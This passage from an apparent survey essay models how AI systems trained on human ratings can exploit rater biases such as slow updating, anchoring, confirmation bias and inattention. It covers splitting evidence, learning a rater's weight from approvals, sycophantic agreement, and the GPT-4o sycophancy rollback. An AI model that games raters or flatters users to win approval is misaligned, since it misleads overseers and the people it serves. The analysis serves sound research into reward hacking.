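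They also find a limit on how much approval the sender can win. Evidence about a wrong answer can't raise the rater's belief on average, so the average final belief across all wrong answers is at most 30%. This means the rater's belief can end at 50% or above for at most 60% of wrong answers, which caps total approval at 72%.

Applying the same argument to odds gives a lower cap. Under the linear rule, the rater's new odds are a concave function of the likelihood ratio, which averages at most 1 for wrong answers. The rater's expected odds that a wrong answer is correct therefore never rise above the initial 3 to 7, so at most three sevenths of wrong answers, or 30 of the 70, can end at even odds. A slow updater thus approves no more than the 60 answers a Bayesian would, however many messages the model sends.

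The last column below shows how close the model gets to this cap with one simple strategy, in which it releases its evidence in a great many tiny pieces and stops as soon as the rater is 50% confident.

| w | Approvals with the best single message | Approvals with many tiny messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 49 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 36 |

Sequences thus remove part of the protection that slow updating gives, without making this rater easier to persuade than a perfect reasoner.

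Graded scores are more vulnerable. If a slow updater scores each answer by how likely it seems to be right, every single-message scheme earns an average of 30%, as it would with a Bayesian rater. But suppose w = 0.5 and the model reveals which answers are right, then proves the right ones a second time. The rater now gives right answers 82.5% and wrong ones 15%, an average of 35%. Further proofs raise the average towards 40.5%. The model never misleads the rater about any answer, and gains only by choosing when to stop sending evidence.

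Azrieli and Das prove that, under the linear model and a wider family of updating rules, the sender can achieve such a gain whenever the sender's payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's estimate. In their example, with a prior of 50% and w = 0.5, the best sequence they describe raises the average estimate to 63.5%, and no sequence can raise it above 75%.

### When splitting the evidence helps, hurts or does nothing

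Kobayashi asks which updating rules make the timing of evidence irrelevant. The main condition is divisibility, meaning that two messages in a row lead to the same belief as both together. Grether's rule has this property if it weights the prior correctly, but the linear rule does not. Splitting evidence across several messages can't hurt a sender who faces a linear updater, because the sender can always send all the evidence at once and leave the other messages empty, and an empty message doesn't change this receiver's belief. Kobayashi proves that in some problems splitting strictly helps.

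An earlier 2025 version of the paper reports a case in which splitting hurts. It uses the running example's prior and threshold, with w = 0.5. The first message moves the correct belief half as far as the best single message would, and the second is the best message available from there. Kobayashi attributes the result to the pull of the prior, which returns each round.

The result depends on which prior the rater anchors on. If the rater anchors on the original 30% for every message, this split lowers approval from 42.9% to 42.2%. If the rater anchors on their latest belief, as in the later theorem, the split raises approval to 43.6%.

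The 2025 version also reports that splitting hurts a sender whose receiver gives the prior too much weight. In the running example with a prior exponent of 1.5, an empty message before the informative one cuts approval from 50% to 40%, because the rater overweights the low prior twice. An empty message afterwards changes nothing, since even odds raised to any power are still even.

According to Azrieli and Das, the effect of successive messages depends on how the receiver combines them. If she considers all the evidence together and the bias affects only her final belief, the sender gains nothing from using a sequence. If she anchors each update to her original prior, repetition has much less effect. A rater with w = 0.25 would stay at 47.5% after any number of conclusive messages and would never approve. Azrieli and Das assume that each update starts afresh from the latest belief, but they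 cite an experiment by Sarnoff (2025) in which many participants' latest belief was not enough to predict their next one, so the assumption doesn't fit everyone.

A rater who reads a whole answer before judging it may come closer to considering all the evidence together than one who scores a conversation turn by turn.

### Learning the rater's evidence weight from approvals

The calculations so far assume that the sender knows w. Pan and colleagues study a sender who doesn't know w and sees only the receiver's actions over T rounds. They measure regret, which in the running example is the total number of approvals the sender loses compared with one who knew w from the start.

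The sender can test a guess about w by making convincing answers just reliable enough to persuade a rater with that w. If the rater approves, the true w is at least as high as the guess; otherwise it is lower. The obvious method is binary search, which always guesses the middle of the remaining range. Its regret grows in proportion to log T.

Binary search ignores the fact that overestimating w is worse than underestimating it. Suppose the true w is 0.7. Guessing 0.6 makes the answers more reliable than necessary and lowers approval from 51% to 47%. Guessing 0.75 makes them slightly too unreliable, so the rater rejects everything. A shop has the same problem when it doesn't know what a customer will pay, because it loses a little money if its price is slightly too low but the whole sale if its price is slightly too high.

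Pan and colleagues therefore have the sender start with a safe guess, the lowest w that permits persuasion, and raise it in equal steps until the rater rejects a convincing answer. The sender then returns to the last successful guess and squares the step size, so 1/4 becomes 1/16 and then 1/256. The table shows this method when w is 0.7.

| Phase | Step | Successful guesses | Rejected guess | Remaining range for w |
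|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | none | 0.786 | 0.286 to 0.786 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.536 | 0.786 | 0.536 to 0.786 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.598 and 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.661 to 0.723 |
| 4 | 0.0039 | ten, from 0.665 to 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.700 to 0.704 |

Four rejections of convincing answers are enough to find w to within 0.004. Each phase includes at most one mistake that adds much regret, and the many successful guesses near the end add little because they are close to the truth. Total regret grows in proportion to log log T, and Pan and colleagues prove that no method can make it grow more slowly. Going from a million rounds to a trillion doubles log T but raises log log T (in base 2) only from 4.3 to 5.3.

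The result extends to any finite number of states and actions. In this setting, the sender first narrows the range quickly, ignoring losses, and then explores from the safe side. If the sender doesn't know the receiver's prior either, the same rate holds with two states and two actions, but in general regret must grow at least as fast as log T.

Training on ratings also provides approvals, so the theorem shows that this feedback contains enough information to fit a policy to a rater's bias, but not that ordinary training would do so as efficiently. The algorithm keeps an explicit estimate of w and assumes one receiver, or one stable type, who knows the scheme in each round. Real ratings come from many people who probably differ in w and seldom know the policy.

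### An anchor from outside

The linear model can also describe the first kind of anchoring if an outside figure takes the place of the prior:

belief = (1 − w) × anchor + w × Bayesian posterior

De Clippel and Zhang applied this rule to the customer with a fixed opinion of a product. Suppose an interface shows the rater a draft estimate of the chance that an answer is right, and the estimate is the same for every answer, so it contains no information. With w = 0.7, the best policy gives these results.

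| Draft estimate | Approvals per 100 answers | False approvals | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.7 | 14.7 | 85.3 |
| 30% | 51.2 | 21.2 | 78.8 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 80% | 80.8 | 50.8 | 49.2 |

For the same w, an anchor at the prior protects the rater, while a flattering anchor does more harm than having no information. The direction of the effect depends on whether the anchor is above or below the approval threshold. This extension is only a sketch, since people may treat a number on a screen differently from their own beliefs.

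### Experiments with people

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, tested whether an anchor has more influence when it comes before or after other information. They analysed responses from 289 people recruited online, each of whom made eight numerical estimates. One group saw the anchor before the background information, and the other saw it after. Within each group, some people saw high anchors and others saw low ones.

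The study's anchoring score was the distance between the estimate and the anchor divided by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower score means stronger anchoring. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second. For a true value of 1,000 and an anchor of 200, these scores correspond to estimates of about 610 and 740.

Wu and colleagues report inconsistent statistics. They give a standardised difference of d = 0.52, within the range of 0.35 to 0.55 that their theory predicted. But their test statistic, t(287) = 6.42, implies a d of about 0.76, and their means and standard deviations imply about 0.79. A d of 0.52 would require a t of about 4.4. If the means are right, the position of the anchor matters more than they report, and the effect falls outside the predicted range. They provide the study's preregistration only on request, so readers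 can't check the paper against the original plan.

The study also had no group without an anchor, so it measures the effect of position and not the total effect of anchoring. A second experiment, with 175 people, found that position mattered more when participants had to remember a six-digit number than a two-digit one. If the finding holds for rating, tired or busy raters would be more influenced by whatever they see first.

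Unlike this kind of anchoring, which gives an advantage to the first signal, linear slow updating gives a slight advantage to the later one. Suppose a person with w = 0.5 starts at 50% and updates linearly on two opposing signals, each correct 75% of the time. A signal in favour followed by one against leaves the person at 49.1%, and the reverse order leaves them at 50.9%.

In rating, the anchor may be an AI system's suggestion. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, which let them control the errors. Everyone saw the same ten tables and judged whether the suggested value was correct. The experiment randomly varied three conditions:

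- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- People who rejected a suggestion either did or did not have to enter the correct value.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions. Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus had a meaningful effect. Having to enter the correct value made people reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared after controlling for participants' characteristics.

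Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had answered questions about AI a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of it missed more errors. Beck and colleagues didn't assign these attitudes at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

The study doesn't measure anchoring on the AI's suggestions, because every participant received them. People caught 82% of misspelt values but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Anchoring or the difficulty of the rules could explain the second figure. On one hard table, only 21% of people accepted the AI's correct suggestion, so they were not simply deferring to it. Separating the two explanations would require a group that extracted the values without help.

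*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers anchored on a language model's suggestions in a deliberately ambiguous task. It leaves open whether people who know more about the subject would anchor less.

### Order and draft scores in preference data

The order of answers in a comparison task may act as an anchor even if nobody intends it to. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of human comparisons, annotators favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. They may have remembered the second answer better. Stronger models may also have written more of the second answers, in which case the preference was partly correct.

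An effect of this size does little damage if the order is random, because it helps every kind of answer equally often. It becomes a systematic bias if the order correlates with some feature of the answers. Suppose answers from a more confident model always came second and gained 5.1 points only from their position. Raters would then choose the confident answer over an otherwise equal one about 52.6% of the time. The reward model's input doesn't include the original position, so the model would learn to score confident answers 0.10 higher. At an optimization strength of 10, training would raise the share of confident answers from 50% to 73%.

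Order can have much larger effects on AI judges. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that swapping the two answers lowered one judge's accuracy on an instruction-following test from 75.8% to 29.6%. The paper's own judge, trained with rewards collected in random order, was much more stable.

An evaluator can favour the first reply it sees even after training on pairs in random order. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes one, trained on human comparisons, that did so in 75.8% of pairs. An earlier test reported an accuracy of 94.9%, but it always put the preferred reply first, so most of that figure reflected order rather than content. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results exposes this error.

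Showing raters a draft score can introduce a bias that random order doesn't remove. Suppose an interface shows raters the current reward model's score, which is 6 points too high for confident answers, and raters move 30% of the way from their own judgment to the draft. Even if their own judgments are unbiased, their ratings of confident answers will be 1.8 points too high. All the raters see the same draft, so they share this bias and agree with each other more than they otherwise would. For this reason, Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators can overstate the quality of data produced with AI suggestions.

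Moving towards a draft score is reasonable if the draft contains information. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy. Its own experiment, on AI judges, assigns earlier scores at random, regardless of the answer's quality, so any influence they have is an error. The same design would work for human raters. Researchers could show some raters a random draft score and others none, then compare their ratings of the same answers.

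## Confirmation bias and the reward for agreeing

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) describes confirmation bias as a tendency to misinterpret new information as support for hypotheses one already holds. People with this bias differ from slow updaters, who give too little weight to evidence on either side. A rater with confirmation bias would judge answers that correct them more harshly than the evidence warrants, and answers that agree with them more favorably.

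A person can still believe a claim after seeing evidence against it without having confirmation bias. Suppose Ann is 90% sure of a claim, Ben gives it only 10%, and both read evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is false. Bayes' rule divides each person's odds by three, so Ann falls to 75% and Ben to under 4%. Ann still believes the claim only because her prior was strong. If she had confirmation bias, she might interpret the same evidence as support for the claim while Ben updated against it as before, and their opinions would move further apart.

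Motivated belief, unlike confirmation bias, pulls people towards what they would like to be true, whether or not they think it likely. A patient who fears a serious illness shows confirmation bias if they see every ache as a symptom, and motivated belief if they dismiss real symptoms because they don't want the diagnosis.

### Misreading contrary evidence

In Rabin and Schrag's model, a person weighs two hypotheses as signals arrive one at a time. Whenever one hypothesis seems more likely, the person has a fixed probability of misreading a signal against it as a signal for it. They don't notice the mistake, so they apply Bayes' rule to the signals they think they saw.

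Suppose each signal is correct 75% of the time, and a person misreads 40% of the signals that contradict their current belief as supporting it. Starting from even odds, they see three signals for a hypothesis and then two against it. They count one more signal for than against, so they are 75% confident. But they must have read the two contrary signals correctly, while they may have misread the second and third supporting ones. Someone who knew about the bias would put the probability at 44%. Rabin and Schrag show more generally that the hypothesis a biased person favours can be more likely wrong than right.

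More evidence doesn't always correct the error. If the first signal is wrong, the person sees support for the false hypothesis in 55% of later signals, because 25% really support it and the person misreads 40% of the other 75%. Their confidence in it therefore tends to grow. In this example, about 7% of people end up practically certain of the false hypothesis no matter how much evidence they see, whereas a Bayesian would eventually find the truth.

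### A pull towards the likelier state

A simpler version, which de Clippel and Zhang include among their examples, drags the belief towards certainty in whichever state already seemed likelier. The confirmation pull c is the share of the way that it moves:

belief in the likelier state = (1 − c) × Bayesian posterior + c

belief in the other state = (1 − c) × Bayesian posterior

In the running example, suppose a rater holds a view on each of 100 questions and the model contradicts it every time. The rater gives each correction a 30% chance of being right, and 30 of them are right. With c = 0.3, a correction's true probability of being right must reach 0.5 / 0.7, or 71%, before the rater is 50% confident in it.

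| c | True probability needed | Approvals per 100 corrections | False approvals | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 54 | 24 | 76 |
| 0.3 | 71% | 42 | 12 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| above 0.5 | over 100% | 0 | 0 | 70 |

A slow updater who gives the evidence the same weight (w = 0.7) approves 51 answers, because the remaining weight goes to the 30% prior. The rater here puts the remaining weight on a belief of zero, so even an empty message lowers the rater's belief in a correction from 30% to 21%.

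A distortion function can describe the pull, but not the misreading in Rabin and Schrag's model. There, the same convincing correction can leave the rater with a belief of 50% if they read it properly, or zero if they mistake it for a flawed one. Concavification therefore doesn't apply directly, although one can still work out a simple case by hand.

If the rater misreads 30% of convincing corrections, approvals fall from 60 to 42, the same number as under the pull with c = 0.3. But 21 of these approvals are false, compared with 12 under the pull. Stronger evidence overcomes the pull, so the model gains by making its corrections more reliable. In this example, stronger evidence doesn't prevent misreading, so the model has no incentive to make its corrections more reliable.

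De Clippel and Zhang also model motivated belief. Their receiver suffers a psychological loss when her belief is far from a preferred one, and she can move her belief away from the evidence, but with a penalty. If the loss grows with the square of her distance from the preferred belief, and the penalty with the square of her distance from the Bayesian posterior, she settles on a weighted average of the two. For someone who would most like to be certain of the view they already hold, this is the same formula as the confirmation pull, so we could not tell from their ratings which bias they have.

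### Why agreement wins more approval

The model in the table can only contradict the rater. If it instead agreed every time, a Bayesian rater would be 70% confident in each answer and a rater with c = 0.3 would be 79% confident. Both would approve all 100 answers, including 30 wrong ones. Always agreeing therefore wins more approvals than always correcting the rater, even when the rater has no bias.

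A more realistic model would agree on some questions and correct the rater on others. Suppose it can pick out 40 doubtful views, 26 of which are wrong, so its corrections are right 65% of the time. The table compares three policies when raters know how reliable the corrections are.

| Policy | Right answers | Approvals, Bayesian | Approvals, c = 0.3 | Approvals, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree every time | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
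| Correct the 40 doubtful views | 82 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Correct only the 30 wrong views, with proof | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |

With a Bayesian rater, the model loses nothing by correcting the doubtful views. With c = 0.3, the rater is only 45.5% confident in those corrections and rejects them all, so the model gains 40 approvals by agreeing every time but gives 12 fewer right answers. Proof would remove this incentive at c = 0.3, but not at c = 0.6. The theorem by Shapira and colleagues shows that training can then magnify the advantage of agreement.

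Confirmation bias can also make persuasion easier. *Reactive Marketing and the Co-Production of (In) Authenticity* (Desai and Liu, 2025) studies companies that post messages supporting social causes and an outside investigator who may check those messages. A consumer with confirmation bias gives the investigator less weight, which can help or hinder the company. The bias can likewise help or hinder a model seeking approval from a rater who approves only at 90% confidence. If the model's answers match the rater's view and are right 70% of the time, the best scheme wins approval for 78% of them from a Bayesian rater and 82% from a rater with confirmation bias (c = 0.3). A rater with this bias could also favour one side when judging a debate between two AI systems.

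### Agreement in preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters rewarded agreement in HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of AI answers published by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

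Any single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, with the other features held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning. Truthful answers were also more likely to win, and truth conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested this conflict with 266 common misconceptions. They wrote prompts in which a user stated the misconception, and compared two answers to each, a persuasive one that agreed and a correction that explained the error. To make the agreeing answers persuasive, they used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 also usually scored the correction higher,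 but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection made answers less likely to repeat a user's mistake or give in to a wrong suggestion. During reinforcement learning, the language model repeated users' mistakes more often and tailored its feedback more to the user's opinion of a text. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the ratings used in that training can't be the only cause of its sycophancy.

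Agreement is often the right response, so counting all of it as sycophancy overstates the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model check whether each user's claim was valid before scoring how far the answers agreed with it. On a test set, the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority verdict of human judges 92% of the time. The gap in the table, in percentage points, is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

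| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | Users of an open website that compares models | Annotators in five countries |
| Overall gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Many pairs were ties. When the answers differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model could still learn from such cases to reward agreement in general.

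The 23-point gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is harder to defend. Its voters usually judge answers to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues suggested might strengthen the bias, but the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. As the stakes of the claim went from low to high, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

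### How people rate sycophantic answers

Preference data shows which answers people chose, but not how those answers affected them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

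Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality in every experiment, by 0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point scale. In the live chat, participants were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. Sycophantic replies also led the people who read or received them to rate themselves as more in the right, by 1.0 to 2.1 points, and made them less willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

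The live chat compared a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable with one instructed to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. These instructions appear in a 2025 preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues published under the same title. The published article acknowledges the lack of a neutral condition and explains that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of condemnation.

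Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one language model. They instructed one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth only the task. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions.

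| Version | Accuracy after repeated challenges |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

People gave the accuracy-first version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. On five-point scales, it scored 0.78 points lower than the version without special instructions for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The policy questions had no agreed answer and the accuracy test was a separate task, so these ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. In another study, 198 people used the model for feedback on their emails, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

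The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the version without special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views in 72% to 80% of cases on standard tests. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports a similar limit. Participants rated neutral or affirmative replies higher than critical ones, but ratings fell as replies became openly sycophantic, though somewhat less for some relationship problems. Training on ratings like these would favour moderate agreement, which is harder to detect than obvious flattery.

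### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a noticeably more sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including more recent data and new uses of user feedback and memory. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

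OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model generally did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of the offline tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. People also seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

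The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B test results are good.

The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs ratings and preferences between answers, so they were poorly suited to finding an error that such ratings could have caused. If users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test that measures approval. But the episode is weak evidence about any particular bias, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements that separate their effects, and a thumbs-up doesn't show why the user gave it.

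### Other explanations for the same ratings

Sycophancy in a model can have sources other than biased raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose scoring rules emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the rules suppressed those values. In another test, placing a description of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with no further training.

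Even when people clearly prefer agreement, at least five explanations predict it.

| Explanation | What should weaken the preference |
|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Asking people who have no opinion on the question |
| Motivated belief | Agreeing with an opinion that the person would rather not hold |
| Liking for praise | Agreeing with the claim without complimenting the person |
| Politeness | Giving agreement and correction the same tone |
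| Reasonable trust in one's own view | Giving the person strong evidence that the correction is right |

Politeness is the easiest explanation to test. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from agreement, making some replies warm and personal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on ratings of quality, and people still preferred the replies that took their side, so a friendly tone alone can't explain the preference. Naveed and Fain changed agreement and tone together in their instructions, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which one lowered the ratings of the accuracy-first version.

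People also appear to enjoy validation for its own sake, which they can do without misjudging any evidence. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments on political conversations with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, they found that people enjoyed the chatbots because of the validation.

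*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, compares a sycophantic AI with one that presents several perspectives without taking sides. This neutral comparison helps to separate the appeal of support from a dislike of criticism. Two of the paper's five studies also include an AI that challenges the user. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic AI immediately gave people emotional and esteem support, which again suggests that people value something other than accuracy in these conversations.

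Reasonable trust in one's own view is the hardest explanation to rule out. Suppose a Bayesian rater is 70% sure of an opinion and thinks a model is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or no better than a coin toss. The rater's probability that the model is reliable should rise from 50% to 57% if the model agrees and fall to 40% if it disagrees. This rater trusts agreeable models more, as many participants did, without making an error. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also models sycophancy without assuming a biased user. It treats sycophancy as a problem in how the AI samples the evidence it presents.

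The studies of ratings don't measure the quantities needed to detect such an error. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they were only after the advice, so nobody can calculate how far their beliefs should have moved. Naveed and Fain recorded opinions before and after each conversation, but the strength of the arguments was unknown. In the misconception test by Sharma and colleagues, the crowdworkers were not the users who held the false belief, so their mistakes show that people can struggle to recognise a persuasive falsehood, but not that they favoured their own opinions.

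A better test would record each rater's confidence in a view, then show them an answer from a source with a known accuracy. Suppose the rater is 70% sure of the view and the source is right 80% of the time. The table shows how confident the rater should be in the original view after seeing the source's answer.

| Rater | If the source agrees | If the source disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 90% | 37% |
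| Confirmation pull of 0.3 | 93% | 56% |

A Bayesian would abandon the view after a correction, while the biased rater would keep it. To control for politeness and praise, researchers could write every answer in the same neutral tone. They could then repeat the test with opinions that people hold but wish were wrong, such as believing they did badly on an exam. Someone with confirmation bias would still resist a correction, whereas someone with motivated beliefs would welcome it.

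## Limited attention, surface cues and repeated arguments

A rater who has no opinion to defend can still misjudge an answer because they did not check it, or could not. Suppose an answer cites a report that in fact contradicts it. A rater might miss this for any of three reasons:

- Reading the report would take ten minutes, and the rater decides that it isn't worth the time. Economists call this rational inattention.
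- The rater takes the citation itself as a sign that the answer is right. The citation then works as a surface cue, like length or a confident tone.
- The rater has no access to the report, so no amount of care would reveal the problem.

Higher pay for accurate ratings should lead more raters to spend the ten minutes checking. It will have less effect on raters who trust the citation and see no need to check, and no effect on raters who can't open the report.

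### When the rater decides whether to read

In the standard model of persuasion, the receiver reads every message without effort. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) drops this assumption. The receiver sees the signalling scheme and then chooses how much effort to make, which sets the probability that she reads the message. If she doesn't read it, she acts on her prior.

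The scheme that works best on a receiver who reads without effort now fails completely. In the running example, the rater gets 70 of 100 verdicts right under this scheme, no more than by rejecting every answer unread. The rater therefore won't make even a small effort to read, and the model gets no approvals.

The model has to make its answers more informative for the rater to read them. Suppose the rater would give up 10 correct verdicts to avoid reading 100 answers. The rater will then read them only if reading raises the number of correct verdicts from 70 to at least 80, so at most 20 wrong answers can look convincing.

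| Cost of reading 100 answers, in correct verdicts | Approvals | False approvals | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 5 | 55 | 25 | 75 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| over 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

As reading takes more effort, the rater becomes more accurate but no better off, because the effort cancels out the whole gain. When the effort required exceeds 30, the rater won't read even if the model is completely honest.

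If some raters are busier than others, the busier ones can protect the rest. Suppose the burden of reading is 5 for the less busy raters and 20 for the busier ones. A model that lets 25 wrong answers look convincing gets 55% approval from the less busy raters and none from the busier ones. A model that lets only 10 look convincing gets 40% from everyone, which gives it higher overall approval unless the less busy raters make up more than 73% of the total.

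Dall'Ara studies a more general case, in which the state can take any value from 0 to 1 and the sender doesn't know the receiver's cost of attention or her standard for acting. If the possible standards cluster around a single peak, one of the best schemes reveals the exact state below a cutoff and sends the same message for everything above it. An AI model following this scheme would describe precisely how bad its weaker answers were and present all the others as equally good. Dall'Ara proves that a small cost of attention raises the cutoff, so the sender reveals more than it would if attention had no cost. The sender also gains nothing by offering receivers a menu of messages with different levels of detail, because a single scheme can produce the same effort and actions.

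Competition between senders can further increase how much information they provide. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) shows that if attention takes enough effort, two rival senders may provide as much information as the receiver would choose for herself, since she can turn to one if the other withholds something. Raters who compare two answers from the same model don't get this benefit.

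### When a helpful sender leaves things out

When attention is costly, even a sender who only wants the receiver to decide well can also have reason to give less information. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, study a sender who cares about the quality of the receiver's decision but not the effort it takes. They show that full information is always best if the decision involves a single issue. With several issues, the sender may do better to withhold some information so that the receiver pays attention to the rest.

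A later paper, *Optimal Attention Management*, illustrates this with a teacher and a student. The answer to each exam question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student answers with any number from −1 to 1 and loses marks equal to the squared distance from the correct answer. Learning costs the student κ times the squared distance between their beliefs before and after, where a belief is a list of three probabilities. The student will tell two neighbouring messages apart only if

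change in the answer ≥ √κ × distance between the beliefs

Telling true from false changes the student's answer by 2, while telling true from uncertain changes it by only 1. The beliefs are √2 apart in both cases. The student therefore finds it worthwhile to separate true from false if κ is at most 2, but to separate true from uncertain only if κ is at most 0.5.

Suppose the three answers are equally common and κ is 1. If the teacher provides all the material, the student learns only which way each question leans, and treats half the uncertain ones as leaning true and half as leaning false. The average loss is 0.22 marks per question. If the teacher instead presents all the uncertain questions together with the true ones, the student learns to tell this group from the false ones, and the loss falls to 0.17.

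When κ is 0.8, the teacher can do better by presenting about a fifth of the true and false questions as uncertain. The student's beliefs then have a shorter distance to move between categories, so all three are worth learning. This gives a loss of 0.14, compared with 0.22 if the teacher provides everything. Lipnowski and colleagues find in general that as attention takes more effort, the best policy changes from playing down the extreme answers to exaggerating the uncertain ones.

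In Bloedel and Segal (2019), *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, the receiver pays to understand the message and not just to learn about the state. The cost is proportional to the mutual information between the message and what she perceives, which has two parts:

information learned about the state + information absorbed about irrelevant variation in the message

A rambling message therefore takes more effort to follow closely than a plain one with the same content. If sender and receiver want the same decision, the best scheme gives a simple recommendation when the right action is clear and full details when it is not. A helpful model reviewing code changes would simply recommend rejecting a disastrous one and save detailed analysis for borderline cases. According to Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, this scheme leads the receiver to give more attention in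 total and to direct it better.

Bloedel and Segal describe two situations in which such a sender should reveal everything. In the first, there are only two possible states, as in the running example, so a helpful model there could not justify hiding evidence as a way to save the rater's attention. In the second, the receiver has a fixed amount of attention that she can't save for other purposes. A rater who must spend five minutes on each answer is close to this case, but one who is paid per answer has a reason to hurry.

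### When detail distracts

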